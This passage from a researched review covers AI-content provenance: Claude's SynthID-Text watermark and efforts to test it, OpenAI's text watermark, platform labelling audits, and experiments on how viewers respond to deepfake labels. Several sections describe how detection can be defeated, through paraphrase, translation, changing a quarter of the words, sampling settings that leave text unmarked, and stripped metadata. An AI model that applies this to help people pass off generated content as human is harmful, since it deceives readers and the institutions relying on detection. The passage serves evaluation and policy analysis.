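The users and the company contradict each other on quality and identification. The users also disagree among themselves about removal, with some calling the watermark easy to remove and others calling it impossible. Nemecek and colleagues observe that people used whichever claim suited their argument, saying either that the watermark would be useless because it could be removed or that it would enable surveillance because it couldn't. Earlier research on similar watermarks supports neither extreme. Light edits usually leave enough of the signal to detect, while paraphrasing with a second model weakens it substantially and translation can destroy it.

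A GitHub program advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars, the site's form of bookmark, within a week of the announcement. Nobody had published evidence that it worked, and users could not check for themselves because no detector was available to the public.

Anthropic also acknowledged that the watermark is sparser in code and factual passages, that short samples are hard to judge, and that a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in a person's essay, there may be too few changes to detect, but if it translates the essay, it chooses every word and the translation carries a watermark. A teacher or editor who found the watermark would therefore know little about whose ideas the text contained.

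In the August post, Anthropic promised a detection interface "soon". It now exists, but the public can't use it. In early December, the company's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, described it as a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for selected businesses that must check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access. Anyone can use Anthropic's free file checker, but the checker's page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, directs anyone who wants to check text to the private preview.

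The restriction appears compatible with the EU's code of practice. Delbianco and colleagues explain that the code lets providers limit access to text detectors while unreliable results could mislead people, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them.

The same help page lists 19 Claude models that now watermark their text. For six of the older ones, according to the page, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes any of three settings that control how the model picks words. A business that builds a product on one of these six models could therefore produce unmarked text without trying to evade the watermark.

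### What would settle each claim

Nemecek and colleagues sort the claims that users and companies make into three classes by the evidence needed to settle them. The public can test some claims with available tools. Testing others requires the vendor's cooperation, because only the vendor can supply the necessary outputs or detector. Testing the rest requires institutions that do not exist yet, such as an accredited auditor with access to the company's keys.

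The class often depends on whether the claim concerns the published method or the system a company actually runs.

| Claim | Published SynthID-Text method | Claude as deployed |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden characters or extra tokens | Public can test | Public can test |
| No loss of quality | Public can test | Needs matched outputs, with and without the watermark |
| Survives light edits but not a rewrite | Public can test | Needs a detector that reports its score |
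| Carries no identifying information | Published design contains none | Needs an independent audit of the keys |

Users can easily look for hidden characters in Claude's output and can see the token counts in the public interface. Their checks so far agree with Anthropic's account.

The claim about identification is much harder to test. SynthID-Text does not write a name or account number into the text, but a company could give each customer a different secret key and identify who generated a passage by trying the keys until one matched. The text would look the same to an outsider whether the company used one key or thousands, so neither Anthropic nor its users can prove from its models' outputs whether each customer has a different key.

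SynthID-Text also has settings that affect the quality of the text and the strength of the watermark. The non-distortionary version puts two candidates in each match. Using more than two makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the model's word probabilities and can lower quality. A company may also switch the watermark off when the next word is nearly certain, which protects code but leaves it unmarked. Anthropic has not disclosed its version's settings. It says internal testing found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but the August post gives no figures.

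A good result for SynthID-Text on an open model shows that the method can work well, but not that Anthropic or Google configured it the same way or that it behaves the same in a much more capable model. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark.

### A test on open models

Nemecek and colleagues ran the comparison that outsiders can't run on Claude. They applied the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary configuration, to two openly available models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

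Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. One answer had a watermark, and another had none but used the same random seed, the starting number for the model's random choices. The third had no watermark and used a different seed, to show how much two ordinary answers differ by chance. The researchers repeated the procedure with 364 programming problems and ten attempts at each. Before starting, they set the largest difference at which they would treat results as equivalent.

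| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose: change in perplexity with watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: change in perplexity with new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Prose: win rate of watermarked answers | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Code passing its tests, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code passing its tests, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
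| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Detector's separation of marked and unmarked prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Detector's separation of marked and unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. The win rate comes from an AI judge that compared the answers but was not told which had the watermark, and 0.5 means no preference. On both models, the watermark's measured effect on prose was no greater than that of changing the seed.

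On code, Gemma showed no measurable loss and Llama lost 3.1 percentage points. Llama's true loss could be larger, because the uncertainty range extends just past five points, the limit the researchers had set for equivalence. These results are still far from the general damage to code that many users predicted.

Detection on code was close to chance. The separation score is the probability that the detector ranks a random marked text above a random unmarked one, so a score of 0.5 is chance. Between 25% and 31% of the marked code samples matched their unmarked counterparts character for character. Most code samples were also short, which made detection even harder.

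Nemecek and colleagues treat this as a problem for the provider, which owes the public detectable output. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark prose but not source code, so a company can comply even if nobody can trace the code its model writes.

The results on prose are more troubling for the law's purpose because, at 200 tokens, the detector missed about six in ten unedited watermarked passages. It used a simple average of the g-values, and Google's trained detector may do better. The study also covered only English prompts and two fairly small models.

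### Looking for Claude's watermark without the key

An outsider can at least ask whether the watermark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to answer this for Claude using only prompts and responses.

The test relies on the same preceding tokens always producing the same g-values. Each prompt gives the model a sentence opening such as "I ate", followed by a string of digits, and asks it to complete the sentence with one of four fruits. The test uses ten openings and nine digit strings. If a watermark is active, a given digit string should push the model towards the same fruit whichever opening comes before it.

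In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran a published version of this test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has a watermark. None of the ten initial configurations detected a watermark, although the test worked on an open model with similar sample sizes.

One possible reason is a rule in SynthID-Text that leaves a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already appeared. The test puts its digit string in the prompt, so if Claude's software counts the prompt as earlier text, the rule will turn the watermark off at the point the test measures. When Desyatirikov made the open model count the prompt as earlier text, the watermark stayed active elsewhere but the test could no longer detect it. It is not known whether Claude's software works this way.

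In a redesigned test, the prompt separated the digits with spaces and the model had to write them without spaces, so the unspaced string first appeared in the model's answer. On Fable 5.1, the share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digit strings. It varied by 7 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not list as watermarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some strings more than others, which could have produced a false pattern. The result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

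By November, Anthropic had added watermarks to the two comparison models. When Desyatirikov repeated the test, the variation on Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 to 47 points. The pattern was nearly the same as on Fable, and there were no refusals. Haiku 4.5 still showed nothing. An open model with no watermark had also produced a variation of 59 points, so a large variation alone does not prove a watermark exists.

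Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, mainly because the pattern appeared on Sonnet 5 after Anthropic began marking it. The final test on Fable alone used nearly 5,000 responses, yet it addressed only whether Anthropic had switched on the safeguard it announced. Desyatirikov could have checked for the watermark directly with Anthropic's detector, but did not have access to it.

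### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues summarise its reasons. Rewriting the text could defeat the watermark, and even a low rate of false alarms would produce many wrong accusations at OpenAI's scale. The company also worried that even a perfectly accurate detector would expose non-native English speakers more often than others, because they rely more on AI for help with writing.

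This last concern differs from the better-known finding that AI-text classifiers wrongly flag non-native writers. Those classifiers rely on style, whereas a watermark detector looks for traces of a key, so a limited vocabulary does not by itself make human writing look watermarked. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy.

When Anthropic made its announcement in August 2026, OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). On 5 October, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would watermark text too, citing the EU AI Act. It described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

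OpenAI's text watermarking system, textGrain, covers eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the European Union (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Business customers who use the models through OpenAI's API can opt in anywhere in the world. Text generated with ChatGPT outside the EU can therefore reach European readers without a watermark.

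OpenAI's text watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages with a false-alarm target of 1%, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. It catches only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. The 80% is about twice the detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text at the same length and false-alarm rate, but the models and detectors differ, so the two figures do not show which watermark is better.

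OpenAI's 2024 objections still apply to these numbers. If a school system checked 100,000 essays written without AI, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 1,000 of them. A student who used ChatGPT could escape detection about five times in six by changing every fourth word. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first.

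## Labels on social media platforms

Once a marked image reaches a social media platform, viewers' chance of seeing a label depends on *d*, the share of images with surviving marks that the platform labels, and *v*, the share of those labels in plain view. Testers have measured both by uploading their own AI-generated files. They have also searched the platforms for other people's AI-generated posts and counted the labels.

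### How a platform decides to label a post

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. All four let users label their own posts as AI-generated, and all but X require it for some realistic content. Instagram's requirement covers video and audio but not still images. TikTok accepts a clear caption, sticker or watermark in place of its official label.

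People who want to deceive others have no reason to declare that they used AI, so platforms also look for evidence of it themselves. If someone makes a video with the platform's own AI tool, such as Veo on YouTube, the platform can label it straight away. For files made elsewhere, software checks for a content credential that follows the C2PA standard, or for a simpler tag in the ordinary photo metadata called Digital Source Type. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, defines this tag, and one of its values marks a picture as AI-generated. A platform with the right decoder can also look for an invisible watermark.

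If the file has no mark and the uploader declares nothing, the platform needs a classifier, a model trained to recognise AI-generated content from the content itself.

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the published policies of 40 social media platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 18 had rules or practices on disclosing and labelling AI content. Nine described looking for embedded marks. Five (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest and Medium) described using classifiers, and only Medium mentioned human review of the results. In May 2026, YouTube added automatic detection based on "internal signals", without explaining them.

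### Where the label appears

The table shows the four platforms' stated practices in August 2026, as Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded them.

| Platform | What creators must declare | Detection methods the platform names | Where labels appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio | Meta's AI tools, industry-standard signals | Some on the post, some only in the description |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people | TikTok's AI effects, C2PA metadata | On the post |
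| X | Nothing | None | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content | YouTube's AI tools, C2PA metadata, an internal system | Some in plain view, some only in the description |

YouTube used to put most labels in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. According to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, only videos on sensitive topics such as health, news, elections or finance also got a more prominent label on the video itself. The company changed this in May 2026. For photorealistic content that AI has meaningfully altered or generated, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announces a label on the video for Shorts (short vertical videos) and directly below the player for longer videos. Animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos still have the label only in the description.

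Instagram's labels were even harder to find in June 2025, when the research organisation AI Forensics examined them. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025) reports that the app often hid the label behind a second click and that the web version did not show it at all. By August 2026 the web version showed labels, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's labels were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 100% on TikTok and X. These percentages are the best available estimates of *v*.

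Few people click on a label even when it is on the screen. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that Instagram displayed its "AI info" label more than a trillion times during 29 days in October 2024. Users clicked on it or took some other action about 60 million times, roughly once per 17,000 displays. This suggests that few users go looking for information about AI, but it does not measure how often they find labels hidden in a post's description, which they may open for other reasons.

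Meta also reported more than 330 million labelled items on Instagram and 360 million on Facebook in those 29 days. Calculating what share of AI content Meta labels would also require a count of the AI-generated posts that had no label.

### Indicator's two upload tests

In a controlled upload test, testers post content they know is AI-generated and check whether the platform labels it. Indicator has run two such tests on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label AI content.

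In its first test, published in October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI images and videos over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google's and Meta's platforms regularly failed to label content from their own companies' generators. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

For its second test, in March 2026, Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

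The results depended on the generator, the platform and the device Indicator used for the upload. IPTC attributes much of the pattern to incompatible metadata. Google and OpenAI put the AI tag inside a C2PA credential, while Meta AI puts it in the ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn seemed to read only the credentials, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked both places but could not interpret Google's more complex credentials, so it recognised only OpenAI's and Meta's files.

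Each of these two platforms therefore handled two of the three companies' files, which probably explains why both scored 67%. The score depends heavily on the choice of generators. LinkedIn would have scored 0% in a test with only Meta's images and 100% in one with only OpenAI's.

Instagram seemed to read ordinary metadata but not C2PA credentials, so it identified only some images from Meta AI. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, had already announced that it was building tools to read both. Gao and colleagues had collected that announcement by June 2025.

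### The September 2026 upload test

Rijsbosch and colleagues repeated the exercise on 21 September 2026 with a wider range of generators. They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Three tools supplied only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers checked each file for metadata, content credentials and watermarks, then posted it publicly from an empty account with standard settings. They posted only the eight videos to YouTube, making 59 uploads across all platforms. After 24 hours, 36 uploads (61%) had an automatic label.

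| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The study's abstract describes the 61% as a rate for content "carrying standard AI provenance signals". That is slightly wrong, because the two files from the generator Luma had only a visible watermark and no machine-readable signal in their metadata. Those files account for seven of the 59 uploads and two of the 36 labels. The platforms labelled 34 of the other 52 uploads, or 65%, which is the better estimate of *d* for files uploaded straight from the generator.

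Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled its video, which suggests that some platforms now use more than metadata. They presumably used a classifier or recognised the visible watermark.

Six of Instagram's 14 labels and one of YouTube's five appear to have been only in the description. If so, 29 of the 59 uploads had a label that viewers could see without clicking, and Instagram's result falls from 82% to 47%.

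Gemini's files received a label on every platform, while those from the Chinese generator Kling received only one label in seven uploads. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files and YouTube did not label OpenAI's video, although the files had valid credentials and both platforms say they read C2PA metadata. YouTube had recognised everything from OpenAI in Indicator's March test. The September video came from OpenAI's playground, a site for trying out its models, which may have affected the result.

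### Why Instagram went from last to first

The difference in tools between the two tests does not explain Instagram's change. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from the companies whose tools Indicator had used. Four of these, from Google and OpenAI, had C2PA credentials, which Instagram had apparently ignored in March. OpenAI's video had a credential but no detectable SynthID watermark, so Instagram can't have relied on that watermark for all four.

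The most likely explanation is that Instagram started reading C2PA credentials between March and September. But five files is a very small sample, and the two teams may have uploaded theirs in different ways. Indicator found that the device affected the outcome, and Rijsbosch and colleagues used a single account over a short period. Instagram's 82% also comes from one prompt and ten tools, so neither that figure nor the 14% is a general measure of success or failure.

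The evidence of improvement is reasonably consistent for the other platforms. Indicator tested the same five platforms twice, and four did better the second time. TikTok's and YouTube's results were higher again in September, but the method had changed, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Labels on posts already in circulation

A controlled upload is an easy case because the tester posts the original file without trying to remove its marks. Other users may post content from a generator that adds no marks, or content that lost its marks when it was edited or copied. To measure how often these posts are labeled, researchers have to identify AI-generated content by eye, so they can't be as certain as in a controlled test that the content is AI-generated.

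In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues at AI Forensics checked how often AI imagery was labelled in the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people judged whether each post contained AI imagery without seeing its labels or hashtags. About a quarter of the TikTok results did. Of these, 58% had no label or other disclosure in the first round of data collection, and 41% had none in a second round ten days later. On Instagram, only 13 posts contained AI imagery, and three of them had a label. On TikTok, 17% of videos that mixed AI and ordinary footage had a label, compared with 53% of those made entirely with AI.

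The organisation then followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost only AI-generated videos. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) classified about 25,000 of these accounts' posts from August and September 2025.

| Disclosure | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Label applied by the creator | 30% |
| Mention of AI in the description only | 12% |
| Label applied by TikTok | 1.4% |
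| Hidden marker with the value "0" | 1.2% |

The researchers think the hidden marker means that TikTok's system checked the post and wrongly classified it as not AI-generated. If they are right, TikTok's detector cleared nearly as many AI posts (293) as it labelled (347).

Labels seem to be rarer still on harmful posts. Professional fact-checkers examined posts from six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025 for a project led by the non-profit Science Feedback. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that only 16.5% of the misinformation posts with AI-generated images or video had a visible label. Most of those labels were on TikTok.

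The most recent evidence comes from the other half of the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 terms related to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". After removing duplicates, posts with several images or videos, and posts made before 25 August 2023, they had 10,722 posts.

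| Platform | Posts with an AI label: risk-related searches | Posts with an AI label: AI-related searches | Labels applied by the creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 18% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | Unknown |

These figures measure how common labels are, but not how many AI-generated posts lack one. X's 1% could mean that X leaves nearly all AI-generated posts unlabeled, or that the searches returned few AI-generated posts.

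The researchers randomly sampled 500 posts, taking 100 from risk-related searches and 25 from AI-related searches on each platform. At least two people judged each post and settled disagreements by discussion. They applied the European Commission's criteria for a deepfake from the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience who watches the post once at normal speed. They identified 177 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of these as deepfakes.

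The risk-related searches returned 43 of the deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a label. The sample is small, so the true rate could be well above or below a third. On individual platforms, between 20% and 50% of the AI-generated posts and deepfakes from these searches had a label. The unlabelled posts had little other disclosure, with only one AI keyword in the captions of all 43 deepfakes.

The abstract's figure of 33% for deepfakes with a "platform-applied" label includes labels that creators added, according to the method section. On X and YouTube, the researchers usually could not tell creators' labels from the platforms' own. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube may therefore have detected fewer than 14 of the 43 deepfakes themselves.

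The abstract also gives a median of 160,000 views for these deepfakes. The researchers calculated it from 59 deepfakes with available view counts, including labelled ones and ones from the AI-related searches. The median shows that deepfakes in the sample reached large audiences, but it does not measure the typical audience of an unlabelled deepfake about war or politics.

Other features of the study could have made the 33% figure too high or too low. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They could not see posts the platforms had already removed, and removal protects viewers better than a label. Some of the posts were more than a year old and may have predated current detection systems, although platforms sometimes label old posts.

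The 33% labelling rate for deepfakes in circulation is about half the 65% rate for machine-marked files in the upload test. Part of the gap probably comes from generators that add no mark and from marks lost before upload, both of which the test excluded. Reading marks better at upload would not help platforms label those posts.

Automatic labelling on TikTok has grown substantially. Creators had applied about 96% of the official labels in AI Forensics' 2025 data, but 37% in its 2026 data. The samples differ, since one consists of accounts devoted to AI content and the other of search results, but the change is too large to dismiss. On YouTube, the share of posts with a label rose sharply among uploads from the third quarter of 2026, just after the company introduced its new detection system. An increase in AI-generated uploads could also have contributed.

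### How platforms strip marks from uploads

Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files from their test posts again where the platforms allowed it and repeated their checks. Most of the original marks had disappeared. Those that remained were signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect, most likely because these tools look for watermarks in the pixels.

A platform can read a credential, label the post and then discard the credential. If someone saves the video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform receives a file without the credential. The share of marks that survive sharing, *s*, therefore depends partly on the same companies that need the marks to label posts.

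AI Forensics found a label that was lost in this way. A YouTube channel that specialises in synthetic explosions posted an AI-disclosed clip of what looked like a nuclear blast. Other people copied the clip to TikTok and other platforms, where it circulated without a label as real footage from Iran. The researchers do not explain how the clip was copied. A screen recording would have lost the credential even if YouTube had preserved it.

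Platforms could reduce the problem by writing their own label into the file. TikTok consistently did this in the September test, adding both metadata and a C2PA credential to the copies users download. YouTube did so for some videos. The European Commission recommended in its 2024 election guidelines that labels stay with content when people reshare it.

### Real photographs with an AI label

Labels also end up on genuine photographs. According to My Mobile, photographers complained in 2024 that Meta had put its "Made with AI" label on real pictures they had edited only with basic tools. Metadata from editing programs can cause this. Adobe, for example, can attach content credentials to anything made or edited with its generative tools, so a retouched photograph may get the same label as a fabricated one.

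Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024, according to techyes' *Facebook instagram ai label update edited content*. Later that year, Meta moved the label for AI-edited content into the post's menu, while fully generated content kept the visible label. The move spared photographers an unfair label on their pictures, but it also hid the label on real photographs altered with AI to mislead people.

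None of the upload tests above included genuine photographs, so they did not measure how often platforms label real pictures by mistake. There is only indirect evidence of such errors. Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, collected more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags and checked a sample against the platforms' own rules. Many TikTok videos that should have been labeled were not. Labels were more common on YouTube but often appeared on videos that did not meet its criteria. In the 2026 sample of 500 posts, five had an AI label even though the annotators saw no clear sign of AI. These posts could be real content labeled by mistake or very convincing AI-generated content.

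A creator who receives a false label often has little recourse. Of the 13 platforms that said they applied labels automatically in 2025, only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to contest them, according to Gao and colleagues. YouTube now lets creators correct a label that its detection system added, but they can't remove it if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated. The option to correct labels protects honest creators, but someone who strips the metadata from a fake before uploading it may also be able to remove any label the detection system adds.

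### The platforms' replies and technical difficulties

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record about Indicator's first audit. Speaking on background, they did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without displaying it to users. Some labels may therefore be missing because platforms chose not to show them.

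Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that Meta could not reliably detect all the AI-generated content on its apps and applied labels somewhat haphazardly, according to Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels*. Instagram has since tested an optional "AI creator" label for accounts that often post AI-generated content.

Reading the marks that generators already add is the easier part of the problem. Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, so a platform has to support both. IPTC recommends that generators put the AI tag in both the ordinary metadata and a credential, so a platform that reads only one can still find it. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, argues that platforms have the engineers to implement C2PA and lack only the will. Results from the September test partly support him, because for most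 of the marked files, at least one platform applied a label where another failed.

Files without marks are much harder to label. A platform has to rely on a classifier, and Rijsbosch and colleagues note that no guidance exists on how to handle the classifier's mistakes. It is also unclear how much AI content should trigger a label when a video mixes real and generated footage. Even with a detailed codebook based on the Commission's guidelines, pairs of trained annotators initially disagreed in about 16% of cases on whether a post was a deepfake.

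## What AI labels do to the people who see them

A platform can label a deepfake correctly and prominently without protecting anyone. Viewers still have to notice the label, accept that AI made the content, stop believing what it claims, and act differently, for example by not sharing it or not sending money. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds.

| Outcome | On real platforms | In surveys and online experiments |
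|---|---|---|
| Noticing the label | Displays and clicks only | A few participants' comments |
| Believing that AI made the content | Not measured | Participants' ratings |
| Believing what the content claims | Not measured | Participants' ratings |
| Acting on it | Likes and pledges of money | Stated intentions to like, share or comment |

The evidence on belief, which matters most for deception, therefore comes entirely from people who knew they were taking part in a study.

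### Noticing a label and accepting it

Platform data reveals little about whether people notice AI labels. Meta's October 2024 figure for Instagram was one click or other action per 17,000 displays of the label. A display counts even if the user scrolls past without looking, and someone can read "AI info" and understand it without needing to click. The share of displayed labels that people noticed could therefore be almost anywhere between 1 in 17,000 and all of them.

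People can miss a label even when there is little else to look at. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), each participant saw a single post with a small banner below the image. Some participants said in their comments that they had not noticed the banner at first. The researchers expect this inattention to be worse in a crowded feed.

Even a more prominent warning doesn't convince everyone. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which some participants were told that the video they were about to watch had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the first experiment, 69% of the warned participants who watched a deepfake believed it was one, compared with 82% in the second and 60% in the third.

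Between 20% and 43% of these believers cited the warning as a reason, while 62% to 80% pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. The warning may have prompted some of them to look for defects. But as deepfakes improve, people who rely on what they see in a video may be harder to convince that it is fake.

### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky mainly wanted to know whether a deepfake still influences people who have learned it is fake. They preregistered all three experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants.

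In the first two experiments, participants watched a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently filmed in secret as he admitted taking a bribe. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. Participants rated whether the person was guilty from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answers.

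The table gives the share of participants who considered the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 87% | 88% |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Deepfake, only participants who accepted that it was fake after a warning | 54% | 45% | 50% |
| Inaudible confession | 12% | 10% | – |

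In the second experiment, the warning removed just over 60% of the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings. The average rating was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with the warning and −0.29 for the inaudible confession. But about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still used it as evidence of guilt.

That last result is less secure than the others. People who accept a warning may differ from those who reject it, so the participants who accepted it are no longer a random sample. The fictional setting is a bigger problem. Participants knew Carter only from the video, and some may have judged him as they would a film character, who is guilty within the story even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule out this kind of explanation.

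The second experiment also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist. The warning did not make participants more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered the guilt rating to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the rating for a genuine video of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49. General warnings seem to make people doubt video evidence whether or not it is real, and the researchers advise against using them.

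A follow-up study by some of the same researchers gave participants background information as well as a video. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, including statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician. All but the control group then watched a deepfake of another witness naming the politician as the driver. Some first saw a warning that the video was probably a deepfake and its content "likely to be false".

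The warning lowered guilt ratings in both experiments, but they stayed well above the control group's. The warning changed opinions about the video more than opinions about the politician. In the first experiment, with other factors set aside, it explained 27% of the variation in whether participants thought the video was fake and 13% of the variation in guilt ratings. In the second experiment, the figures were 18% and 6%.

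In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning lowered guilt ratings more when she was introduced as a doctor, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Participants already discounted the socialite's accusation, so the warning had less influence to remove. Together, the warning and the damaging introduction removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

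Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept relying on the accusation because they had no other explanation for the crash. If so, a label might work better alongside a correction that explains what really happened. The warning in this study was much harder to miss than a typical platform label, because it appeared by itself for at least five seconds and said the content was probably false.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

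Most platform labels describe only how someone made the content. Wittenberg and colleagues call these process-based labels and distinguish them from harm-based labels, which say that the content could mislead. An AI-generated holiday card and a fabricated news photograph would both get the first kind of label, but only the photograph would get the second.

The researchers compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, with no label or with one of several. Participants said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated their belief in the post's claim.

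Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that described the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

These effects are small. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person who saw the label would be more sceptical than a randomly chosen person who did not about 54% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. For an effect of 0.34, it is about 60%.

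The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on any of the four intentions in either experiment. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced people's stated willingness to share or like the post. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that the AI label's lack of effect could be an advantage for a process-based label, since platforms also put it on harmless content that people have good reason to share. It is a weakness if the label is meant to slow the spread of fakes.

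Later evidence suggests that wording matters less for belief. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested German versions of "AI-generated" and "Misleading" on 877 Instagram users in April 2025. Both labels lowered the belief that the event in the image had happened, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The effect of the "AI-generated" label was about twice as large as in the first American experiment. Country, study design and greater public awareness of AI could each explain the difference. The German study did not measure sharing, where wording had made the clearest difference in the American one.

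### Labels on articles and arguments

A label may also lower belief in content that is accurate. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC web page. For a random half, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. Most studies of AI labels recruit volunteers from online panels, but this one used a random sample of addresses, so its results are a better guide to the whole population.

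| Outcome | Effect of the label | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | −0.16 | 5 points |
| Interest in learning about the policy | −0.10 | 4 points |
| Support for the policy | No clear effect | 5 points |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | No clear effect | 5 points |

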